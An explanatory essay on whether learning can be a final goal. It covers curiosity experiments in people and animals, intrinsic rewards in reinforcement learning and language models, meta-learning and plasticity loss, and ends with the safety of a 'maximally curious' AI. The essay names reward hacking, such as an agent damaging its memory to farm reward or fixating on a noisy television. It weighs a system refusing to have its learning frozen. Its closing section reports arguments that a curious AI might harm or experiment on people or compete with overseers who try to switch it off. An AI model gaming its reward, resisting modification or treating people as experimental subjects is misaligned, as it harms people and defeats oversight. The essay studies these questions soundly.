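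Iigaya and colleagues confirmed that people, too, want advance news more when they have to wait longer. But a dislike of uncertainty would have the same effect, since a longer wait means more time spent uncertain. Losses provide a better test, because someone who wants news only to savour it has no reason to ask about a loss. Under the surprise model, the more uncertain the loss is, the more reason that person has to avoid the news.

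van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, showed people a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with a sum of money attached to each colour. In some rounds both sums were gains and in others both were losses. The computer drew one marble, and the result counted whether or not the participant saw it. Participants were more curious about gains than about losses, as savouring predicts. Yet greater uncertainty raised their curiosity about both, and by about the same amount. The pattern held in a further experiment where seeing the result meant waiting three to six seconds longer, a price people accepted in 45.4 per cent of trials. So the pleasure of good news accounts for part of the demand for information, at least in people, but not for all of it.

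The good-news explanation has a simpler version for animals. A pigeon learns to like a symbol that comes before food and mostly ignores a symbol that comes before nothing, so it chooses the option where the likeable symbol appears. Ajuwon and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning is enough by using goldfish, which also learn by association. Eight goldfish each made more than 500 choices between a signalled and an unsignalled 50 per cent chance of food. They learned to tell the signals apart but developed no preference for being informed. This is only mild evidence against the simpler version, because the fish may find such symbols less rewarding than pigeons do. The starlings' behaviour is also hard to explain this way, since the symbol would have to be worth much more to them than the food it signals.

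The desire for knowledge is harder to separate from the desire for relief. Bennett and colleagues modelled their players as suffering a penalty for each moment of uncertainty, and this fitted 37 of the 40 players better than a model in which information had only practical value. On that account, the player pays to learn the result as a means of ending an unpleasant state. An experimenter could test which of the two a player wants by also offering a distraction that made the player forget about the lottery. Someone who wanted only relief should accept the distraction as readily as the news, whereas someone who wanted to know would still ask for the result. The lottery experiments did not offer this choice.

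Another explanation is that information is usually useful outside the laboratory. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, compared several such theories and found that the values people and animals place on information are well suited to solving problems in natural environments. This could explain why the preference evolved, but a monkey that gives up water for information need not be working out how to use it. Singh, Lewis and Barto chose their agents' reward for its usefulness, yet the agents had no use in view when they opened empty boxes. If "for its own sake" means that a creature's present choices don't depend on a further use, the monkeys and the lottery players are reasonably good examples, with the reservation about relief. If it means that usefulness played no part in producing the want, probably no evolved creature wants anything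 for its own sake, including food.

### Do people look for progress?

Learning a language or a skill takes sustained work, unlike finding out a lottery result, which takes a moment and teaches nothing that applies elsewhere. A learner has to choose which of many possible subjects deserve that work. One proposal is that people are drawn to activities in which they are improving, or making "learning progress". *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) traces this idea to artificial intelligence and robotics, where researchers used it to build machines that choose what to explore.

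Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested it on 382 people online. The participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and found out at once whether they were right. In three of the four monster families, the monsters' features predicted their tastes, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the tastes were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, people played 250 rounds with whichever families they chose. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other group no aim. Everyone received a dollar regardless of performance.

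The model that Ten and colleagues fitted to the choices gave each family a score:

score = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

The success rate covered a person's last 15 guesses about that family, and learning progress was the change in success between the first and second parts of those 15. The weights w₁ and w₂ differed from person to person. For more than 70 per cent of people in each group, this model fit their choices better than models with only one of the two terms, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. About 64 per cent of the people whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with about 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out low success rates.

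The evidence that people *seek* progress is weaker than these figures suggest. In the group without an aim, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 on a normalised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many people probably had a negative weight and moved away from activities in which they were improving. Nobody had to give anything up to make progress, either. Still, about 30 per cent of that group mastered all three families although nobody had asked them to learn anything. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) also found an attraction to progress in 102 children playing a hiding game. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that adults were more likely to stay with an activity while they were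 making more progress.

Surprisingly, the group told to learn spent 37 per cent of its rounds on the random monsters, where an even split would have given 25 per cent. These people were trying to learn, and perhaps wanted to, but they put the most effort into the one family they could learn nothing from. They seem to have treated a high error rate as a sign that there was much left to learn, a mistake that some machines built by engineers also make.

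### Writing learning into a reward

An intrinsic reward is one that a machine computes from its own learning, surprise or novelty instead of from success at an outside task. Engineers usually multiply it by a number that sets its importance, then add it to the reward for the outside task.

The simplest is prediction error. Before acting, the machine predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

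reward = (what it observed − what it predicted)²

For images, the reward is the sum of the squared differences over the numbers that describe the picture. A machine gets the most reward by going where its predictions are bad, which is sensible if practice will improve them.

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the machine's beliefs. If h stands for a hypothesis and x for the observation, then:

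information gain = Σₕ P(h | x) × log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

The result is in bits. Suppose the ad program has an ad B whose click rate is equally likely to be 2 or 10 per cent. If one showing of B brings a click, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50 to 83 per cent, a gain of 0.35 bits. If it brings no click, the probability falls only to 48 per cent, a gain of about 0.001 bits. Since a click is unlikely, the expected gain from one showing is about 0.02 bits. If the program already knew the rate, the gain would be zero, although each click would be as unpredictable as before.

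Learning progress is a difference between two errors:

learning progress = error before practice − error after practice

Measuring information gain requires explicit probabilities over hypotheses, which large neural networks seldom provide in a convenient form, whereas measuring learning progress requires only a record of past errors.

The measures can favour opposite activities. Imagine a robot that can practise any of three tasks, with its errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

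| Task | Error before practice | Error after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the reward is prediction error, the robot prefers the noise, which gives a reward of 1.0 every time. The learnable task gives 0.8 at first and less as the robot improves, so learning reduces its reward. When rewarded for learning progress instead, the robot prefers the learnable task, because the other two give no reward. Once it has mastered that task, it has reason to move on.

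The robot must estimate its progress from a limited number of attempts, so chance can look like improvement. Suppose a person guesses about the random monsters with a constant true success rate of one half. Their success rates over 7 guesses and the next 8 will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. Longer records reduce this false progress, but they also make the measure slower to respond to real progress.

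### The noisy television

In 2018 Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested prediction error as a reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games, without giving them the games' scores. The agents still scored well in many of the games, partly because of how people design games. Advancing brings new scenes, which are hard to predict, while dying usually sends the player back to a beginning that the agent has seen many times and can easily predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore tends to stay alive and advance, even though it gets no reward for winning.

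The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel unpredictably. Each change produced a new surprise, however often the agent had watched. Agents that also received a reward for reaching a goal in the maze took much longer to learn to reach it when the television was there, though some succeeded after longer training. This is called the noisy-television problem, and the television corresponds to the pure noise in the robot example and to the random monsters.

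The television example also exposes a weakness in the test of whether an agent will give up reward to learn. An agent that stays at the television seems to pass, because it gives up the reward at the end of the maze for observations that are of no use to it. But it stays even though it learns nothing there, so it is pursuing surprise. One can tell it apart from an agent that pursues learning only by checking whether the agent stops giving up reward when its errors no longer fall.

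*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a second 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, avoided much of the problem by changing what the agent had to predict. One neural network, whose settings were random and never changed, turned each game screen into a list of numbers. A second network learned to predict that list from the same screen, and its error served as the bonus. The error is high for unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar. Unpredictable changes from one screen to the next no longer matter, because the agent isn't predicting the next screen. With this bonus added to the game's score, agents passed average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one. Strictly, though, the bonus rewards novelty rather than learning, so a television with an endless supply of unfamiliar pictures could still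 attract the agent.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models. A common way to train a model to reason is to give it problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones, but the model can settle early on a narrow range of approaches. In *CDE: Curiosity-Driven Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Dai, Song and colleagues added two bonuses to counter this. One is larger when the model gives an answer to which it had assigned a low probability. The other is larger when several estimates of how well the answer will do disagree. The bonuses improved results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about three points. They measure surprise and disagreement rather than learning, and the researchers judged them by the mathematics scores, so curiosity in this design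 is a means to better performance.

Other work rewards or selects for learning more directly. *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Gaven, Carta and colleagues, describes language-model agents that choose which goals to practise. The agent learns to predict its chance of success at each goal and how fast that chance is changing, then favours the goals where it predicts the most progress. It generalises between similar goals, so it can make these predictions even for goals it has hardly tried. In a simulated environment with a large and changing set of goals, MAGELLAN was the only method compared that mastered all of them.

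In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a conversational agent earns a reward when an exchange improves its estimate of what kind of person it is talking to. This rewards learning progress about the user and encourages the agent to ask questions. The purpose is again practical, since the designers want advice that fits the user better.

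None of these results shows that the trained models want to learn. An experimenter could look for such an aim by switching off the bonus and all further training, then offering the model useless information that it could get only by doing worse at its task. "Useless" here means useless for the outside task, because information directly earns the model reward while the bonus is on. If the model sought the information with the bonus off, and only where there was something to find out, that would be evidence that information-seeking had become part of what it does. It might still be a habit left over from training rather than a desire to learn.

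### Does "learning" name a goal at all?

One objection is that "learning" is an empty goal until somebody specifies what to learn and how to measure it. The robot example supports this, since "seek what you can't yet predict" and "seek what you are getting better at predicting" sent the same robot to different tasks. Even with learning progress fixed as the measure, what counts as progress depends on the subject. A robot could spend years memorising a printed table of random digits, and its errors would fall steadily, but it would learn nothing about the world outside the table. What is learnable also depends on the learner. A coded message is noise to a machine that can't break the code, but a machine that nearly can could learn a lot from it.

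Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a formula used in a recent review of curiosity research may be suboptimal, and that progress should be measured by the size of the change in error, whether the error falls or rises. Suppose the learnable task changes and the robot's error on it goes from 0.5 back up to 0.8. The ordinary formula gives a progress of −0.3, which steers the robot away from the task even though it could learn from it again. Taking the absolute value makes progress 0.3, so the robot returns to the task.

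However, using absolute values makes the reward exploitable. A robot that could damage its own memory would earn 0.3 for forgetting a task and another 0.3 for relearning it, and could repeat this indefinitely. With the ordinary formula, the loss and the gain would cancel. Absolute values also worsen the short-record problem, because chance differences on a random task no longer average out to zero.

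The objection doesn't show that learning can't be a final goal, though it is right that there is no single goal called "learning" that a designer could switch on. "Winning" is just as undefined until someone names the game and the scoring rules, yet people play chess for the sake of winning. Once a designer has chosen the subject and the measure, a learning goal such as "reduce your errors at predicting the weather" is as definite as "get clicks". Two systems described as curious may therefore have very different goals, and one has to look at each system's measure to know its goal. Measuring the ability to learn new tasks, instead of progress on given ones, leads to meta-learning and has its own difficulties.

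### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

A second objection is that a reward for learning destroys itself. The robot's errors on the learnable task can fall from 0.8 to 0 and no further. However it divides up its practice, the successive gains add up to

(0.8 − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = 0.8 − eₙ

where e₁, e₂ and so on are its errors after each session. The total can never exceed 0.8. The expected information gain about ad B has a limit too. With two equally likely rates there is one bit to find out, and no number of showings can be expected to yield more. After that, every action earns the same reward of nothing, and a system that cared only about this kind of learning would have no reason to prefer one action to another. An ad program that wanted clicks would never be in that position while it had visitors.

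It seems odd to conclude that learning was therefore never a goal. Somebody who wants to read every Jane Austen novel for its own sake will eventually finish, but has a final goal until then. Appetites also fade when satisfied, and hunger is still a motive even though it stops after a meal. Harlow put "satiation" in the title of his 1950 report on the puzzle-solving monkeys. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026), which takes human curiosity as a model for artificial agents, describes it as strongest at intermediate uncertainty and gradually satiated as information accumulates.

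The limit also applies only to a fixed subject. If weather patterns change or advertisers supply new ads, there is more to learn, and a real environment rarely runs out of learnable problems for a system of limited ability. The objection matters to an engineer who relies on curiosity to keep a machine active. In a small, closed environment the bonus fades, and the machine will then act on whatever other rewards it has, if any. It might also look for ways to keep itself supplied with problems, which is one reason to ask separately whether an AI with such a goal would be safe.

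### Active inference

So far, learning has been either a means to some outcome or an extra term that an engineer adds to a reward. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, the quantity by which an agent chooses its actions includes both outcomes and learning. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-wrote, explains that the agent has no separate reward. Instead, the agent represents what it wants by giving high prior probability to the observations it prefers. For example, an agent that wants cheese has a model in which observing cheese is likely, and it acts to make its observations match that model.

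The agent chooses the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, a standard way to write this is:

score of a plan = expected value of ln P(outcome) + expected information gain

P(outcome) expresses the agent's preference as a probability, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the gain is now in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A plan can score highly by leading to preferred outcomes, by resolving uncertainty about the state of the world, or both.

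Suppose an ad campaign has one showing left. Ad A gets clicks on 5.4 per cent of showings, and ad B on either 2 or 8 per cent, equally likely, for an average of 5. An agent that cared only about clicks would show A. Now suppose an active-inference agent has preference probabilities of 0.9 for a click and 0.1 for no click. A then scores about 0.0088 higher on outcomes. But A's rate is already known, so showing it has no expected information gain, while showing B has a gain of about 0.0101, which gives B the higher total score. The agent therefore gives up 0.4 percentage points of click probability for information that it will never use. If its preference for clicks were much stronger, say 0.999 to 0.001, it would show A.

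This agent gives up more to learn B's rate than the knowledge can later return, so by this test it values information beyond its use. It stops doing so once it knows the rate. Wilson and colleagues describe such agents a little differently, saying that they reduce uncertainty when they expect this to improve future performance. Information often improves performance, but the standard formula adds the information gain even when no future choice remains. An agent could behave as they describe by planning over the whole future and counting only preferred outcomes. Information would then have value in the way Good described, and the formula's second term would be unnecessary.

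Whether the agent *wants* information depends partly on how one reads the formula. Wilson and colleagues identify its desires with its prior preferences over observations, which don't include information gain. On their reading, seeking information is part of how the agent pursues what it desires. Yet in the last showing it gives up some of what it desires for knowledge that can't help it get any more. If a person did that regularly, and only when there was something to find out, most people would say that she wanted to know.

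## Can the ability to learn be the objective?

Having knowledge is different from being able to acquire it, and a system could in principle aim at either. A person who speaks four languages may have become hopeless at picking up a fifth, while someone who speaks only one may have a gift for languages that she has never used. An agent that wants to know ad B's click rate has what it wants once it knows the rate. An agent that wants to be able to learn might not care about that rate, but it would care about anything that could stop it from finding out the next one.

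Intrinsic rewards such as learning progress are based on what a system learns. To score its ability to learn, an engineer has to test it on tasks it has never encountered.

### How meta-learning works

Meta-learning turns this into a training objective. Let θ stand for the system's settings before it meets a task. The engineer looks for the θ that minimises

average over tasks T of: error on T, starting from θ and taking a few learning steps on T

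The error comes from fresh examples of the same task, so memorising the few examples used for learning doesn't help. Training runs in two loops, one inside the other:

1. The system starts from θ and learns from a handful of examples of one task. This is the inner loop.
2. The procedure measures the error on fresh examples of that task.
3. After several tasks, the procedure changes θ slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average error, and the system starts again from the new θ. This is the outer loop.

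For the ad program, θ could be just two numbers: the click rate the program assumes for a new ad, and how far each result moves its estimate. The inner loop updates the estimates during one campaign, and the outer loop compares many campaigns. The comparison might show that new ads usually draw about 3 clicks per 100 showings, so a program that starts from 3 per cent has better estimates after 50 showings than one that starts from 50 per cent.

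Suppose an engineer has to choose between two systems:

| System | Error on a new task now | Error after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 9% |
| Q | 40% | 3% |

Ordinary training keeps P because it scores each system as it stands, while meta-learning keeps Q because it scores each system after it has had the chance to learn. The better choice for the engineer depends on how long each task lasts. If the error rates stay at their starting level for the first five uses and then drop, Q makes 1.5 more mistakes than P over that period. It then makes 0.06 fewer mistakes per use, so it catches up only after 30 uses in total.

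Meta-learning would select a fixed system R that makes errors 2 per cent of the time over Q, even though R learns nothing, because the objective measures only final performance. It selects for learning only when the tasks differ so much that no fixed system does well on all of them. If half the tasks reversed the right answers of the other half, R would make errors 2 per cent of the time on one half and 98 per cent on the other, and Q would score much better.

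An engineer who wanted to reward learning itself could score the fall in error instead. Q would then get 37 points, P would get 1 and R none. But this would also reward starting badly. A system whose error fell from 95 to 20 per cent would get 75 points and beat Q, despite being much worse at the task both before and after.

### Is learning Q's goal?

There is a fair case that the ability to learn is the objective. People say that a heart is for pumping blood because evolution kept the hearts that pumped well. The outer loop likewise kept Q's settings because Q learns well with them, so one can say that those settings are for learning. The engineer also chose the objective to get a system that could learn.

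But when Q is given a new task, its inner loop only lowers its errors on five examples of that task. The average error over all tasks, which reflects the ability to learn, appears only in the outer loop. This is another form of the gap that Hubinger and colleagues described between a training objective and what the trained system aims at. In some designs, engineers write the inner loop, so anyone can read what it minimises. In others, the outer loop trains a network that adapts through its own memory. Nobody has written down what that inner process improves, so one would have to infer it from behaviour.

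Q also had no opportunity to seek learning during training. It received the five examples whatever it did, so a tendency to look for more could not have raised its score. If an ad program chooses its own ads, however, an outer loop could favour programs that try unfamiliar ads early in a campaign. It would favour this exploration only as far as it brought more clicks, in line with Good's theorem. Outer loops can also have less welcome effects, and researchers have found that meta-learning can alter a recommender's behaviour.

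Nothing in Q's error rates shows that it seeks out or protects chances to learn. To test for this, an experimenter could tell a system that it will face only tasks it has already mastered, and offer it one percentage point of accuracy in exchange for freezing its settings for good. A system that adapts only for the sake of its tasks, and understands the offer, should accept. One that valued the ability to learn would refuse. The experimenter would also have to offer the same bonus for a change that left learning intact, because a system that refused both offers might simply dislike changes. The system's training should not have rewarded such refusals either, because keeping the ability to learn helps with almost any goal in a changing world.

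A second test is needed to check whether the system seeks opportunities to learn. It could be given a choice between repeating a mastered task for full marks and practising an unfamiliar one for fewer, with no later use for what it learned. If it kept choosing the unfamiliar task until it had mastered that too, and then moved on to another, it would begin to look as if it wanted to exercise its ability to learn. Q, as described, can do neither of these things, because it only outputs answers to tasks and has no control over its own training.

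### Learning that never finishes

Meta-learning still treats each task as something to solve. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) propose treating learning as adaptation instead, so that the agents worth studying are those that never stop improving. Researchers usually assume that an agent learning backgammon or Go will play a vast number of games, reach the best possible play, and then have no more need to learn. Abel and colleagues admit that their proposal leaves open what the goal of learning is when a task has no final solution, and how to measure progress towards it.

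Their position concerns what researchers should study and doesn't imply that an endlessly adapting agent wants to adapt. Another of their "dogmas", the hypothesis that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal, bears more directly on whether a designer can make learning the objective. The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent can rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. They doubt that such comparisons always make sense, for instance between a walk on the beach and breakfast. A designer who adds "ability to learn" to a reward for clicks has to decide how many clicks that ability is worth, and there may be no right answer. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) also object to judging agents that never stop learning mainly by their expected sum of rewards, and to searching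 for optimal policies.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had already given a mathematical account of such agents. It starts with a "basis", which is a set of fixed ways of behaving. For a neural network, each assignment of values to its connections could be one member. A learning rule looks at everything that has happened so far and picks a member of the basis to act next. The definition then has two parts:

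- An agent is a *continual learner*, relative to a basis, if switching among members of the basis can reproduce its behaviour and it never settles on one member for good.
- A problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if every one of the best agents for it is a continual learner.

Suppose an ad program's basis has two members, "always show the florist" and "always show the shoes". If the shoe ad will always be better, showing it every time is best, and the program can stop learning. If visitors' tastes keep reversing at unpredictable moments, any program that settles on one ad will eventually show the wrong one, so the best programs never stop switching.

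Abel and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated grid that had ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At each step, the grid had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching versions, and the agent was not told when it did. They compared two forms of a standard learning method. One kept correcting its estimates by a tenth of each new error, while the other made smaller and smaller corrections until it hardly changed. The first earned more reward on average, which the researchers call unsurprising.

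The simple running average described earlier for the ad program is the same kind of method as the one that lost. After 10,000 showings, one more result moves the estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the error. If an ad's click rate then rose from 3 to 6 per cent, the estimate would need another 10,000 showings to reach 4.5 per cent. A program that always moved its estimate by a hundredth of the error would cover, on average, nearly two-thirds of the gap within 100 showings, though its estimates would fluctuate more when the click rate was steady.

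The definition depends heavily on the choice of basis. If the basis contains the rule "show whichever ad drew more clicks in its last 100 showings", a program that follows this rule uses one member of the basis forever, so it no longer counts as a continual learner, although it behaves as before. A thermostat in changeable weather does count as one relative to the behaviours "always heat" and "never heat", because it switches between them forever, even though its rule never changes. Wiener's distinction between changing the method and changing the data had the same problem. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis is seldom arbitrary in practice, because designers have limited memory and computing power and must pick a class of behaviours that they can build.

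Even with a sensible basis, the fact that an agent never stops learning isn't evidence that it wants to learn. The definition ranks agents by reward-based performance, and the best ones keep learning because the world keeps changing. Their learning is a means to an end, just like the ad program's early trials of ad B.

### Plasticity and empowerment

A designer who wants to use the ability to learn as an objective needs a way to measure it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of *plasticity*, an agent's capacity to let what it observes shape what it does. The paper defines plasticity by analogy with *empowerment*, an older measure of how far an agent's actions shape what it later observes. A driver with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because they can bring about more outcomes.

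For an agent in a particular environment, plasticity is a sum over its actions:

plasticity = Σᵢ I(observations before action i ; action i | actions before i)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. Empowerment has the same form with actions and observations swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

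Abel and colleagues prove that the two compete. Over the same stretch of time,

plasticity + empowerment ≤ m

where m is roughly the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of possible observations or of possible actions, whichever is smaller. Their illustration is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light that is either on or off. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a hidden coin toss decides the light. Each look at the light gives the mouse one bit of news, which it can act on. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely. The light there reflects only the mouse's own choice and carries no news about the coin. In the rooms between, the mouse trades some of one for some of the other. It can't have the maximum of both at once, but it can alternate, spending time on the left to find out and time on the right to control.

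This measure is positive for some systems that never learn and zero for some that do. A thermostat in unpredictable weather has positive plasticity because the temperature affects what it does, yet it never learns. An agent that learns its way through a maze where nothing happens by chance has zero plasticity, however much it improves, because its actions fully determine what it sees and its observations add nothing to a record of those actions. Abel and colleagues point out the second result and suggest variants that measure how far observations change an agent's policy or internal state. Those variants would come closer to measuring learning, in the sense of a lasting change in how a system responds.

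In September 2026, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out what an agent would do if plasticity were its only objective. At each step, their agent earns

log₂ [P(action, given what it has just observed) / P(action, before it observed that)]

and it plans ahead to collect as much of this as it can. If four observations are equally likely and the agent responds to each with a different action, it earns log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If it can tell in advance what it will observe, it earns nothing.

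Lucas and Precup put the agent in a small grid with two rooms. In one, the agent could move about freely. In the other, every action sent it to a random square. The agent headed for the random room, where it controlled nothing and its surroundings kept prompting new responses. In a simpler world with two states and two actions, the best policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. These are preliminary results from toy worlds whose probabilities were given to the method in advance, but the outcome follows from the formula, which rewards the agent for reacting whether or not it learns anything. As with the noisy television, the agent keeps reacting but learns nothing. Lucas and Precup hope to combine plasticity with empowerment and an outside reward, which would give the agent a reason to leave the random room.

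### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Engineers have a more practical reason to care about plasticity, since ordinary neural networks can lose it. They use the word to mean how well a network can still learn something new, which is closer to everyday usage than the measure in bits. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, which makes a network do badly on tasks it has already learned.

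Psychologists showed the effect in small networks around 2000. The best-known demonstration with modern methods is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024). They used a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories and trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean the networks were getting worse at learning. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and sometimes did worse.

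The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by a widely used reinforcement learning method. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed at every attempt.

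Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units had become almost inactive. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments. Penalising large connection values also helped in many cases, while several popular training techniques made the loss of this ability worse.

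The networks did not protect their own ability to learn, because training scored them on the current task and losing that ability did not lower their score until the next task came. Engineers added continual backpropagation, a maintenance rule separate from that score, because they wanted a network that could keep learning. The rule preserves the ability to learn but does not make it a goal of the network.

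These experiments used networks that are small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a preprint from the company Zyphra, reports tests for the same loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers), excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn and repeated this cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how fast its errors fell. Training on the other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model became slower at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters.

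From these results they estimated when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has read. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly agrees with earlier findings by another team. That prediction is an extrapolation to more than three times the size of the largest model tested, and today's leading models are far larger still. The measured effects were also small, so the result is better evidence that growth alone doesn't remove the problem than that it already troubles the largest models. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they read all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole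 cause.

A system can keep adapting without changing its network. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that store notes from earlier work and consult them later, while the underlying language model stays frozen. On a set of 97 tasks, an agent based on the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of single attempts without a memory, 10.3 per cent with a memory of its experience, and 17.0 per cent with a memory built from instruction. If learning is a lasting change in how a system responds, such an agent learns even though its model doesn't. But notes have limits. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that methods which adapt a model through its prompt fit each new stage quickly but do worse on later tasks. It concludes that continual learning is not one ability, since only some changes in the world call for changes inside the model.

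*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., October 2026) lists ten properties that a lifelong learner should ideally have. For example, it should learn through one uninterrupted life without being told when a task begins or ends, and it should keep both its old skills and its ability to acquire new ones within fixed limits on memory and computing power. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in a single agent, although existing methods may achieve some of them separately. One property is close to curiosity, because it requires the agent to pick up knowledge and skills before any reward makes them useful. Meinert and colleagues want this because the agent may need them later in the same life. Such learning is therefore a means to an end for the designer, though it might become a goal in itself for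 the agent.

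## Would an AI whose final goal is to learn be safe?

Elon Musk thinks that an AI with learning as a goal would be safer than most. When he founded xAI in 2023, he said that the safest kind of AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find a world with humanity in it much more interesting than one without. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reports that he thought the rest of the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would then have to decide whose morality to use.

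Musk's view had changed little by 2026. In January he posted that the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were curiosity about the deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator*. In February he argued at more length on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes, and would find wiping people out far duller than watching them flourish. He called this probable, not certain. He also said that humans would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so on his view safety depends almost entirely on what the AI values.

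The argument needs three premises:

1. People are among the most informative things that the AI could study.
2. Studying them requires leaving them free and well.
3. Training can produce an AI with this goal.

### Are people informative enough to keep?

Musk supports the first premise by comparing people with rocks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that an AI that maximises something would instead compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. When Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, made a similar point, Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little of interest. But Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that the AI could make many different robots.

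The blogger Scott Alexander adds, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that a curious AI's interest in people would run out. Scientists have sometimes set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, including some that the rats did not survive. The robot rewarded for learning progress likewise stopped earning reward from an activity once it had no more to learn from it. People have children and invent things, so they would stay informative for much longer than a rock. Still, the AI would compare what it could learn from another century of human history with what it could learn from something new.

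The best answer for a defender of the plan starts from Musk's remark that eliminating humanity would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells and lose it the information about how humanity would have developed. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing the planet. On this argument, people only have to be worth more to the AI than the little it would gain by removing them, even if other things in the universe are more interesting. Uncertainty also supports the defender's case, because the AI can always study people later if it keeps them, but may be unable to get the information back if it destroys them.

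This is a much better argument than the comparison with rocks, but it assumes an AI that already has free access to the solar system. An AI confined to Earth would compete with people for the same land and power stations, and they might try to switch it off. The argument also gives the AI a reason to keep some people, but not all eight billion.

### Would a curious AI leave people free and well?

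Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might keep people in tanks, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He predicts that it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations.

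The control group is the most serious of these cases because it is ordinary scientific method. Suppose the AI wants to know whether loneliness shortens lives. If it watches free people, it may find that lonely people die younger, but it can't easily tell whether loneliness caused their illness or resulted from it. It could find out by picking ten thousand people at random and making them live alone. For many questions, interfering with people in this way teaches more than leaving them alone. Human researchers don't run the loneliness experiment because they care about the people in it or answer to others who do, but curiosity alone provides no such reason.

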